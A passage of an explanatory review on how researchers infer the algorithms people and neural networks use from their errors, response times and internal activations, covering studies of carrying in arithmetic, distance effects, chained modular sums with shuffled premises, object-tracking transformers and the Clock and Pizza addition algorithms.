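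McClelland's network does not prove that children lack rules. In *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, Jansen and van der Maas (2002) sorted children statistically by their answers, without fixing the rules in advance. Several of the groups matched Siegler's rules, but others did not. The dispute shows that checking whether a rule matches children's accuracy on each problem type is too weak a test. Siegler's list of rules did not include gradual weighing of evidence, and researchers could detect that omission only by varying the problems within each type.

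### Response times

Adults rarely get simple sums wrong, but they take longer over some than others. Psychologists use these response times much as they use errors. For example, if each carry is an extra operation, each one should lengthen the response time even when the answer is right.

*Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (Cho, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 90 students and 5,400 small networks. All the numbers had four binary digits, so the problems differed in their number of carries but not in length. The students solved the problems in their heads, and their response times include only correct answers.

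The networks were recurrent, so each fed its output back in as input. A network received both numbers at once and estimated the probability that each digit of the answer was a 1. It then revised the estimates step by step until its confidence in every digit passed a threshold. Cho and colleagues trained each network until it solved every possible problem, which left no errors to study, so they counted the steps instead. The network figures below are for the largest networks with the strictest threshold. In subtraction, "carries" means borrows.

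| Carries | People, addition | Networks, addition | People, subtraction | Networks, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81 s | 1.76 steps | 3.46 s | 1.49 steps |
| 1 | 4.29 s | 2.03 steps | 5.04 s | 2.40 steps |
| 2 | 4.75 s | 2.44 steps | 6.85 s | 3.68 steps |
| 3 | 5.43 s | 2.82 steps | 8.46 s | 4.52 steps |
| 4 | 6.11 s | 3.12 steps | – | – |

Each borrow in subtraction added about 2.9 times as much to people's response times as each carry in addition. For these networks the ratio was 3.0, but it ranged from about 2.8 to 5.2 across the nine settings that Cho and colleagues tried. Practice might also explain part of the pattern, because the networks had fewer examples of problems with more borrows. Of the 136 subtractions in the training set, 81 needed no borrowing and only 9 needed three borrows.

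The students had just learned to carry column by column, and their times fit that method. The networks also took more steps on problems with more carries, although nobody gave them a carrying procedure and they revised all the digits together. A steady rise in time therefore doesn't show that a system works through the columns in order. Cho and colleagues argue that the spread of times helps distinguish the methods, because it grew with carries in people and in the networks but would not grow in a rule-based system following the standard method. Their argument holds only if every carry takes a fixed time. If some people carry faster than others, the differences between them add up with each carry, so the spread grows even if everyone follows the standard method.

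The full distribution of times can still distinguish mechanisms that have the same average. For example, someone looking for a coin hidden in one of *n* boxes needs about *n*/2 tries on average if they open the boxes in order. Someone who picks a box at random each time, forgetting which ones are empty, needs *n*. Both averages double when the number of boxes doubles, and if the forgetful searcher opens boxes twice as fast, the average times are equal. But the orderly searcher never takes more than about twice the average time, while the forgetful one takes longer than that in about 14% of searches.

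van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional signatures of computation*, applied this idea to people looking for a small pixelated face among as many as 320,000 black and white pixels. They compared the search times with those of three models. The first sampled places at random while keeping a record of the evidence, the second used that record to choose where to look next, and the third was a simple neural network that looked at random patches and checked promising ones again. For all three models and for the person with the most trials, average time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the image. The shapes of the distributions differed, however, and the neural network's came closest to people's on two separate measures.

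This comparison needs a lot of data. The person with the most trials completed 1,398 searches, while the others averaged 171, so the researchers divided each search time by the size of the image and pooled the results. This assumes that search time is proportional to image size. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues also caution that, as with errors, different mechanisms might produce similar distributions and one system might use several mechanisms.

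### When distance helps and when it hurts

The direction of an effect can tell us more than its size. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied questions about order, such as whether Leo is taller than Zoe. People can answer by chaining together facts they have been given: Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe. Russin and colleagues call this step-by-step algorithm the algebraic strategy. The geometric strategy relies on a ranking learned earlier. For example, most people can tell that a windmill is larger than a toaster by comparing their rough sizes, without going through the objects in between.

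The strategies predict opposite effects of distance, the number of places between the two items in the ranking. Suppose people learn a ranking but remember each item's position with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one place. They would then compare neighbours correctly 76% of the time and items three places apart correctly 98% of the time. With the algebraic strategy, if each link in the chain has a 5% chance of failing, after which the person guesses, accuracy falls from 97.5% with one link to about 93% with three.

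Russin and colleagues had 40 people learn an order of seven items. When tested on these items with no useful facts on screen, people were more accurate the farther apart two items were in the order, but this distance had no significant effect on their response times. When tested on new items with the facts on screen, people became slower and less accurate as distance grew. The two tests differed in both the items and the display, so the comparison is clearer in a second experiment that kept these much more alike. About a hundred people read eight statements about which of two animals was heavier, then compared two animals according to the statements. Accuracy rose with distance for people whose statements matched the animals' real weights and fell for people whose statements put the animals in a shuffled order.

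Language models behaved much like people. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and fell with distance on invented facts about people's heights. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had instead found accuracy rising with distance for facts given in the prompt. A model could turn the facts into a ranking as it reads them and then compare positions. So a fall with distance is evidence of chaining, but a rise does not show that the model learned the ranking during training.

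To test the interpretation, the researchers altered the internals of Qwen3-32B, an open model. When they erased the part of its activations that encoded an item's rank, the model did worse on familiar facts but could still work out answers by reasoning from facts in the prompt. They then disabled the 32 attention heads (components that pull in information from earlier in the text) that attended most to the relevant facts. This reduced accuracy after reasoning but had little effect on familiar facts. Each strategy depended on a different part of the model, as the distance effects had suggested.

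### Reasoning tokens as a measure of time

The length of a language model's chain of thought is the obvious counterpart to human response time. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans*, compared the two on seven kinds of task. Problems that took people longer tended to get longer chains of thought, and the kinds of task that took people longest tended to need the most tokens.

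Token counts can serve as a proxy for how much sequential computation a model performs, because writing each token takes another pass through the network. Each pass goes through the same number of layers however hard the problem is, so a model that answers immediately has no useful response time, and studies of implicit reasoning have to rely mainly on errors. Cho's networks were different because they could keep revising an answer for up to 30 steps without writing anything.

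A model might write more tokens because it is chaining facts together, double-checking its answer, or following a wordy style it picked up in training. It might even work out the answer in the first pass and then write an explanation. The token count alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Human response times also include reading the question and pressing a key. A correlation between tokens and seconds therefore suggests that the same problems are demanding for people and the model, but they could still be using quite different algorithms.

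Limiting the number of tokens gives better evidence because it shows whether the model needs them. Russin and colleagues measured accuracy at limits of up to 1,024 tokens and found the limit at which each model reached 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models, that limit was higher for new facts than for familiar ones, and it grew with distance for the new facts. If the extra tokens had been padding, a tighter limit should have reduced accuracy no more on distant comparisons than on near ones.

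## A controlled experiment on chained sums with shuffled premises

Outsiders rarely know which problems a large language model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether a problem is hard for the model or just unlike any in its training data. Lin and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on problems they generated themselves.

A typical problem gives three premises, a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a and c = 4 + b, and asks for c. The first premise combines two numbers, and each later one combines a number with the variable from the step before. Here a is 8, b is −5 and c is −1, which becomes 22 because the arithmetic is modulo 23. The model had to answer without writing any steps.

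The model was a 12-layer version of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design. Lin and colleagues trained it from scratch on 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, plus every possible one-step sum. A template fixes the numbers and operations, and each one appeared with two sets of variable names. With only one set, the model failed on familiar templates when the names changed. To stop the model from reusing memorised results, they excluded test problems whose first two steps matched those of a training problem.

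### Premises in a fixed order

When every training problem listed its premises in the order of calculation, the model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. It scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, although its training data included no problems that long.

Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to see how the network did this, copying in activations from a run with a different first number. The activations that most affected the answer were at the end of each equation, in deeper layers for later equations. We would expect this if the network finished each calculation at the end of its equation and passed the result on.

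Lin and colleagues ran a second patching test to see what the network passed on. They swapped in activations from a problem with different numbers but the same value of d. For example, a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5 make d equal to 15, and so do a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10. The swap's effect on the answer largely disappeared after the second equation, but it continued when d differed as well. The later activations therefore seem to carry the value of d rather than the numbers that produced it, which is good evidence of a step-by-step algorithm.

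### Premises in a shuffled order

Lin and colleagues next trained the model on problems with shuffled premises, using up to five orders of each template. It still got every two-step problem right, but with the test premises in forward order, its accuracy fell to 87% at three steps, 57% at four and 43% at five. With reversed or random premises, accuracy at five steps was 37% or 38%.

They then sorted the problems by how many equations subtract a variable. For example, b = 3 − a subtracts a variable, while b = a − 3 subtracts a number. The table gives the accuracy on problems in forward order, with each figure based on 100 problems. The percentages in parentheses show what share of problems of that length fall into each row. They are not from the study, but we can calculate them from its method of generating problems, in which each equation after the first has a 25% chance of subtracting a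 variable.

| Variables subtracted | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (56%) | 100% (42%) | 92% (32%) |
| 1 | 83% (38%) | 33% (42%) | 20% (42%) |
| 2 | 35% (6%) | 8% (14%) | 4% (21%) |
| 3 | – | 12% (2%) | 5% (5%) |
| 4 | – | – | 3% (0.4%) |

To explain this pattern, Lin and colleagues proposed that the model chains the numbers, meaning that it ignores the variables and adds up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. If the equations are a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, chaining gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. The order of the premises makes no difference, because numbers can be added in any order.

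The shortcut fails when the middle equation is b = 3 − a. Because a is the sum of 6 and 2, subtracting a should subtract both numbers, but chaining adds them and gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15 instead of 22.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues sorted the fixed-order model's results on seven-step problems in the same way. That model's accuracy barely changed with the number of subtracted variables. Something about learning from shuffled premises therefore made subtracting a variable hard, since it is not inherently hard for a network of this size.

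### How well chaining fits the results

Chaining produces the right answer whenever no variable is subtracted. Otherwise, it gives some numbers the wrong sign, which shifts the answer by twice their sum. Because 23 is odd, the answer is still right only if that sum is a multiple of 23, which happens about 4% of the time, no more often than a guess would be right. We can therefore calculate the overall score of a model that only chains numbers.

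| Steps | Chaining alone | Lin and colleagues' model, forward order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 45% | 57% |
| 5 | 35% | 43% |
| 6 | 27% | 23% |

The model did more than chain numbers. A quarter of two-step problems subtract a variable, and it got all of them right. It also solved 83% of the three-step problems with one subtracted variable, while chaining would solve about 4% of these. Its results come closer to those of chaining as the problems get longer, so it may have had a sound method for short problems and used the shortcut when that method failed.

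Accuracy alone can't show that the model was chaining, even on long problems. At five steps with two or more subtracted variables, the model scored between 3% and 5%, which is as consistent with guessing as with chaining. At four steps it did slightly better, with 20 right answers out of 200, compared with about 9 expected from guessing.

Longer problems also contain more subtracted variables. At least one variable is subtracted in 44% of three-step problems and 68% of five-step problems. Weighting the accuracies in the first table by the shares in parentheses gives overall scores of 90%, 57% and 39%, close to the observed 87%, 57% and 43%. This match confirms only that the shares are about right. It can't show whether the extra subtractions explain why accuracy falls with length, because the calculation uses each length's own accuracies.

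To isolate the effect of the mix, we can keep the three-step accuracies and change only the shares to those of five-step problems. The overall score then falls from 90% to about 75%, assuming that accuracy with three or four subtracted variables would be between 4% and 35%. The changing mix therefore accounts for about 15 of the 51 points lost, or about 21 if we hold the five-step accuracies fixed instead. Most of the rest comes from problems with exactly one subtracted variable, on which accuracy drops from 83% to 33% to 20% as the problems get longer. Chaining wouldn't produce that decline, since its accuracy on those problems would be about 4% at every length.

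On problems with subtracted variables, the model was more accurate when the premises came in the order of calculation. On three-step problems with two subtracted variables, it scored 35% in this forward order, 26% in random order and 15% in reverse. On four-step problems with one, it scored 33%, 23% and 15%. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a network that computes each variable as it goes would do better in forward order. Lin and colleagues argue that order had little effect, as one would expect from chaining. That is true of problems without subtracted variables, on which the model scored 100% in every order at three and four steps.

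### An unreliable step

A step-by-step algorithm could also produce many of these errors if it often failed when subtracting a variable. If the model solved 92% of five-step problems with no subtracted variables, and had only a 20% chance of handling each subtracted variable correctly, its accuracy would fall to 18% with one and 4% with two. Guessing would keep it near 4% with three or four. The observed accuracies for zero to four subtracted variables are 92%, 20%, 4%, 5% and 3%.

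The same idea fails on three-step problems. One subtracted variable reduces accuracy to 83%, so two should reduce it to about 69%, but the model scored 35%. The chance of handling one subtraction correctly would also have to fall from 83% at three steps to 20% at five, even though the operation is the same. A step-by-step algorithm might become less reliable on longer problems, perhaps because it has to search more premises for the next variable. But without an independent measure of that difficulty, this assumption could fit almost any set of accuracies.

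### Counting signs instead of taking steps

Another method is always correct and never computes the intermediate variables. It gives each number the sign in front of it, then flips that sign once for every later equation that subtracts a variable. An even number of flips cancels out, so it only matters whether the number of flips is odd or even.

Take a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a and c = 4 + b again. The 6 and the 2 each have one later subtraction, so they become negative. The 3 and the 4 have none, and the answer is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, or 22. If the last equation is c = 4 − b instead, the 6 and the 2 flip twice and stay positive, while the 3 flips once. The answer is then 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. In general,

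answer = Σ *sᵢ nᵢ* (−1)^*mᵢ*, wrapped round at 23

where *nᵢ* is a number, *sᵢ* is +1 or −1 according to the sign in front of it, and *mᵢ* is how many later equations subtract a variable.

A model that counted signs perfectly would have the same flat error profile as a perfect step-by-step model. So the fixed-order model's flat profile doesn't show that it worked step by step, and that conclusion depends on the patching results.

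An imperfect sign counter could also produce the shuffled model's errors. Counting the flips requires working out which equations come later in the calculation. When the premises are shuffled, the only way to do this is to follow the variable names, and longer chains give more chances for error. If no equation subtracts a variable, there are no flips to count, so the order doesn't matter. Sign counting therefore predicts near-perfect scores in the top row of the first table and lower scores for longer problems in the rows below. Unlike chaining, it can explain why the model often got problems with one subtracted variable right.

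Transformers, the type of network that includes GPT-2, can learn methods like this. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can track many kinds of sequence with far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. In one of their examples, a marker on a circle either advances or reverses direction at each step. Lin and colleagues' problems have the same structure when read from the last equation back to the first, with each number moving the marker and each subtracted variable reversing its direction. Small transformers learned tasks of this kind almost perfectly on sequences of 100 moves, though the moves always came in order.

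Liu and colleagues call such methods shortcuts because they need few layers, but unlike chaining, they give the right answer on every sequence. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) found that small models learned the last variable in shuffled chains of plus and minus signs before almost all the others, which suggests that they may have counted the minus signs.

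### Too little practice

The rarity of a problem type doesn't easily explain the biggest drop in the first table. At five steps, problems with one subtracted variable are the most common type, at 42% of the total, yet the model scored 20% on them. It scored 92% on problems with no subtracted variables, which make up only 32%.

Rarity could still matter if the model had to learn each position of the subtraction separately. A five-step problem can subtract its one variable in any of four equations, and each arrangement makes up about 11% of problems. The abstract of *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* reports a similar result in a different task, where success on the second step of a problem depended on having seen particular combinations in training.

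The model may also have had too little training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on problems of two, three and four steps. The models learned to solve them without writing the steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. Lin and colleagues used the same number of templates for every length from two to five, so their model may have learned a general method for short problems but had too few examples to extend it to longer ones.

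Their follow-up experiments support this. They repeated the training with a 24-layer GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and then gave it more templates. A larger model did no better when it started from random weights, so the earlier training seems to have mattered more than size. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems with premises in random order.

| Variables subtracted | Original model | Pretrained 24-layer model | Same, with 50,000 templates per length | Same, with 500,000 five-step templates |
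|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | 3% | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 35% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 26% | 44% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, because the model still fails when most of the variables are subtracted. But a model that scores 97% with one subtracted variable and 92% with two is not chaining numbers on those problems. Its remaining errors are concentrated in the rarest problems, in which all four later equations subtract a variable. Liu and colleagues found a comparable weakness in models that had learned to tell whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. These models did worse when the number of ones was unusual in training, probably because they counted the ones first and had not learned what to do with unfamiliar totals.

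The number of examples can't be the whole explanation. With 50,000 templates, about 2,300 five-step templates subtract three variables, and the model scored 70% on such problems. With 500,000 templates, about 2,000 five-step templates subtract four variables, and the model scored only 44% on those problems. But problems with four subtracted variables were a much smaller share of the five-step training set, so this comparison doesn't fully separate difficulty from rarity.

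Different models' error patterns also suggested different methods. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that Lin and colleagues trained on the same task, scored 89%, 81%, 74% and 61% on five-step problems with one to four subtracted variables in random order. A step-by-step algorithm that got each subtraction right 89% of the time and made no other errors would score 89%, 79%, 70% and 63%, which is very close. In forward order, though, Qwen scored 98%, 79%, 62% and 40%, and no constant success rate per subtraction fits those scores.

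### What patching showed about subtraction

Lin and colleagues also examined the pretrained 24-layer model's activations as it solved three-step problems. They changed the first number and found which tokens' activations affected the answer. When the equations contained no subtracted variable, only activations at the number tokens and the final output position affected it, whatever the order of the premises. This suggests that the model combined the numbers directly, whereas both chaining and sign counting would work out the variables.

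When an equation subtracted a variable, the activations at that variable's token mattered too. Lin and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because the model needs the variable's value exactly where the shortcut fails. The result also suggests that the model was obtaining something like that value, so the model may have combined numbers directly when that worked and tracked variables when it didn't.

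Lin and colleagues ran this test on a different, pretrained model because they considered the original model, whose accuracy had collapsed, too inaccurate for the analysis. The pretrained model solved 90% of random-order five-step problems with one subtracted variable, so its activations can't show what the original model did when it failed.

### The large language models of 2024

Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They told the models to answer directly and ignored any response that included the steps. They kept every intermediate result between 0 and 22 so the models could use ordinary arithmetic.

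All four models did worse as the number of subtracted variables rose. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps was not its main difficulty.

The pattern persisted when Lin and colleagues rewrote the equations as sentences about apples, such as "C's number of apples equals A's number of apples minus 12."

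| Model and order of premises | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, forward | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 93% | 33% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forward | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reverse | 91% | 67% | 5% |

Lin and colleagues infer that these models probably rely on shortcuts too. Chaining explains why problems without subtracted variables were easy, but not why Claude solved 79% of the problems with one, or why reversing the premises reduced its score from 35% to 5% on problems with two. As with the small model, a mixture of methods seems more likely. Premise order can affect models even when they write out their reasoning.

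These models are two years old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones. The closest recent result is in *SanSi* (2026), which includes a puzzle where each person says that another tells the truth or lies. Each accusation of lying reverses the answer, much as subtracting a variable reverses signs. The puzzles also contain irrelevant statements, so counting all the accusations wouldn't work. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was trained on puzzles of up to eight steps but kept its accuracy above 75% only up to three. A model that could run its layers repeatedly before answering managed eleven steps with four passes.

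Larger models can do a fair amount without writing anything down. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% when the prompt added meaningless filler, such as a series of numbers, before the answer. However, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that accuracy on mathematical benchmarks fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when several open models had their written reasoning erased and had to answer immediately. A model that fails Lin and colleagues' problems when it must answer at once may therefore solve them easily when it can write out the steps.

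### Wrong answers that could settle the question

Two problems show which mistakes each candidate method would make. Both begin with a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 − a, but one ends with c = 4 + b and the other with c = 4 − b.

| Method | Answer when c = 4 + b | Answer when c = 4 − b |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct method | 22 | 9 |
| Chaining the numbers | 15 | 15 |
| Reversing every subtraction of a variable, so that 3 − a becomes a − 3 | 9 | 1 |
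| Working step by step, but reading one subtraction of a variable as an addition | 15 | 16 or 22 |
| Working step by step, but guessing the result of a failed step | Any number from 0 to 22 | Any number from 0 to 22 |
| Counting signs, but getting one number's sign wrong | 3, 11, 14 or 16 | 1, 5, 15 or 20 |

An answer of 15 to the first problem would rule out several of these mistakes, but it could come from either chaining or misreading one subtraction. The second problem distinguishes these two explanations. No single problem distinguishes every method, so researchers would need to compare wrong answers across many problems with different numbers.

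The chaining example in Lin and colleagues' published paper shows why the choice of numbers matters. Its equations are m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m and b = z + 22. The right answer is 22, and chaining gives 44, which wraps round to 21. But m is 11, so z is 0 whether the model computes 11 − m or m − 11, and a model that reversed the subtraction would still get the problem right.

A few dozen wrong answers would distinguish chaining from guessing. The model missed 80 of the 100 forward-order five-step problems with one subtracted variable. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over the 22 other numbers, each wrong answer that matches the result of chaining favours chaining over guessing by about 22 to 1. Lin and colleagues don't report the wrong answers. Their appendix on larger models and more data gives only accuracy and loss (a measure of how well the model predicts the right answer), and their appendix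 on subtraction gives only patching results.

It would also help to know where in the chain the subtraction came. A model might handle a subtracted variable only in the last equation, where it can add up the earlier numbers and flip the sign of the total. On problems with one subtracted variable, such a model would score about 36% at four steps and 28% at five, not far from the observed 33% and 20%. But it would score only 52% at three steps, where the actual model scored 83%, so this limitation can't fully explain the results either. Lin and colleagues have put their materials on GitHub, so other researchers could retrain the model and sort its errors by the position of the subtraction and by the answer it gave.

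## Small trained models whose algorithm can be checked from the inside

Lin and colleagues counted the errors of one model trained on shuffled premises but patched the activations of a different model, so the patching could not confirm their reading of the errors. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, collected both kinds of evidence from the same models. They trained small language models to follow objects through a long series of rearrangements, as in a shell game. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms, and each model's errors and activations pointed to the same one.

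### Tracking rearranged objects

Each problem was a sequence of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects. The model had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement, without writing out any working. Li and colleagues usually started with Pythia-160M, a small open 12-layer model already trained to predict ordinary text, and trained it further on 900,000 sequences.

The two algorithms differ in how they use parity, which is whether an order takes an odd or an even number of swaps to reach from ABC. Swapping the first two letters of ABC gives BAC, so BAC is odd. Swapping the last two letters of BAC gives BCA, so BCA is even. Every other route from ABC to BCA also takes an even number of swaps. Three of the six orders are even (ABC, BCA and CAB) and three are odd (ACB, BAC and CBA).

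Parity is easy to track over a long sequence, because a model only has to count the odd rearrangements and check whether the total is odd or even. If 47 of 100 rearrangements are odd, objects that started as ABC must end up as ACB, BAC or CBA, but parity doesn't determine which.

Li and colleagues considered four candidate algorithms:

- The sequential algorithm applies the rearrangements one at a time, one per layer.
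- The parallel algorithm handles the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. With three objects, a model could do this by keeping two counts, one of them for parity. Li and colleagues didn't expect it to work with five.
- The associative algorithm merges neighbouring rearrangements into one, then merges the results, much as someone might work out 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 as 6 × 35. The merged groups double in length with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.
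- The parity-associative algorithm finds the parity of the final order in the first few layers by counting. It then uses merging to work out which of the orders with that parity is the right one.

These algorithms move information through the network differently, so probes and patching should give different results for each. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the current order, or just its parity, from each layer. For the patching test, they changed the first rearrangement, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position, and checked whether the original answer came back.

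| Algorithm | Orders a probe can read | Parities a probe can read | How far the restored stretch must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Rise steadily with each layer | Rise steadily, or stay unreadable | One position further with each layer |
| Parallel | All, after a few layers | All, after a few layers | The whole sequence, after a few layers |
| Associative | Double with each layer | Double with each layer, or stay unreadable | Twice as far with each layer |
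| Parity-associative | Double with each layer | All, after a few layers | The whole sequence to restore parity, but twice as far with each layer to restore the rest |

Accuracy alone rules out the sequential algorithm in this form. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so if it processed one rearrangement per layer, it could follow only about a dozen. Yet the trained models were almost perfect on sequences of close to 100 rearrangements.

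### What the wrong answers revealed

Accuracy can't distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one while both get everything right, so Li and colleagues tested the models on increasingly long sequences until they failed. They separately recorded the lengths at which accuracy on the full order and accuracy on its parity fell below 98%.

A model that computes parity separately may still get it right after losing track of the order. With three objects, it would then be guessing among the three orders with that parity, so it would get the order right a third of the time, and its wrong answers would all have the right parity. A model that computes parity only as part of the order should lose both together. If it then guessed among all six orders, it would get the order right a sixth of the time and the parity right half the time.

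The two cutoffs would not be exactly equal even for the second model, because some wrong orders have the right parity by chance. If its errors were random, its parity accuracy would fall below 98% only once its full-order accuracy fell below about 96.7%. The gap is tiny here because accuracy dropped steeply once it began to fall. If a model's accuracy declined gradually, the two cutoffs could be far apart, and someone might wrongly infer that it computed parity separately.

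Li and colleagues found both patterns, with three objects and with five. In models whose probe and patching results fitted the associative algorithm, accuracy on parity and accuracy on the order held up to the same sequence length. In models whose results fitted the parity-associative algorithm, accuracy on parity held up for longer sequences than accuracy on the order. For every model, probing and patching gave the same classification.

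A more specific patching test supports this interpretation. When the changed sequence ended in an order with the same parity as the original, both groups of models showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the associative models still showed it, but the parity-associative models showed the parallel pattern, with parity settled by about the third to fifth layer. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that distinguished odd rearrangements from even ones, which a model would need to do to count the odd ones. In one such model for three objects, one head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative model did so at more than 3% of the lengths.

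### How the algorithm varies between models

The two groups made different errors early in training. Models that ended up with the parity-associative algorithm first learned the parity of the order across the full 100 rearrangements, and only later the order itself. In the other models, accuracy on both improved together. Li and colleagues could therefore classify a model after 10,000 training steps, about 7% of the way through.

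They used this early test to compare many models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with up to 12 orderings of the training data. The GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Changing only the order of the training examples could change the algorithm, so a finding about one trained model may not hold for another with the same design and data.

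The researchers inferred these proportions from errors alone, because they did not wait for the probe and patching patterns to develop in every model. This is reasonable because errors and internals agreed in the models they did examine. Another experiment also supports it. When they first trained models to predict only parity, the models later showed the parity-associative error pattern, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm.

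In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences that grew from 10 rearrangements to 25, 50 and then 100. After training on 25, all five were perfect at that length, so tests on short sequences would not have shown the difference between them. Only two could already handle 50, and these turned out to be the associative ones.

### Neither step by step nor a shortcut

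None of the evidence pointed to the sequential algorithm. In an interview for MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li said that the models organise changes into hierarchies instead of following them one by one. Many of the associative algorithm's intermediate results are combined rearrangements rather than orders of the objects. For example, it may merge the fifth to eighth rearrangements before computing where the first four leave the objects. Merging gives the correct answer for any sequence the network has enough layers to cover, so the algorithm is not a shortcut in the sense of being right only on certain problems.

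These models neither worked step by step nor took a shortcut, so a researcher who considered only those two possibilities would have misidentified the algorithm. The parity-associative algorithm is even harder to classify, because it begins with a quick rule that can't solve the problem and then adds a method that can.

Li and colleagues caution that the predicted patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. One reason to take this seriously is that the models failed not far beyond the length of their training sequences, although twelve layers of perfect merging could cover 4,096 rearrangements. They may have learned to merge only at positions seen in training, or learned something narrower than merging. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that transformers trained to combine permutations of five objects learn largely separate solutions for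 each sequence length. If so, a curve of accuracy against length might not describe a single algorithm.

The label "parity-associative" also doesn't specify how a model works out the order once it knows the parity. Li and colleagues deliberately left this open because different training runs seemed to do it differently. With three objects, the models sorted the six orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order, but the pairings varied from run to run.

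These results all come from small models trained on an artificial task. Larger models reading English may do something different. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that pretrained models tracking objects moved between boxes gathered the relevant facts all at once, after the question named a box.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

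When a model makes no errors, its confidence may still follow a pattern. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers, with totals wrapping round at 59. They compared two networks that were both 100% accurate. One used ordinary attention, which can vary how much it draws on each input, and the other always weighted both inputs equally.

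Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock algorithm adds the angles, so on a 12-hour clock 1 o'clock (30°) and 3 o'clock (90°) make 120°, which is 4 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and in general the line a midpoint falls on identifies the sum.

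This method has a weakness. The numbers 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The closer two numbers are to being opposite, the weaker the signal. For inputs *a* and *b*, the algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

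Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. When *c* is the right answer, the factor that appears in both formulas equals 1. The Clock score is then the same for every pair, while the Pizza score depends on the difference between the inputs. On the 12-hour clock, the Pizza score is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and zero for 11 and 5.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this dependence in the score each network gave to the right answer. They divided how much the score varied among input pairs with the same difference by how much it varied overall. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention, so the difference between the inputs explained most of the variation, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. It was 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention.

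The fixed-attention network avoided errors by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every problem wrong at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The ordinary network was 100% accurate with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. The fixed-attention network's perfect score therefore did not reveal that its method failed systematically, because the network ran several copies of the method that failed on different problems.

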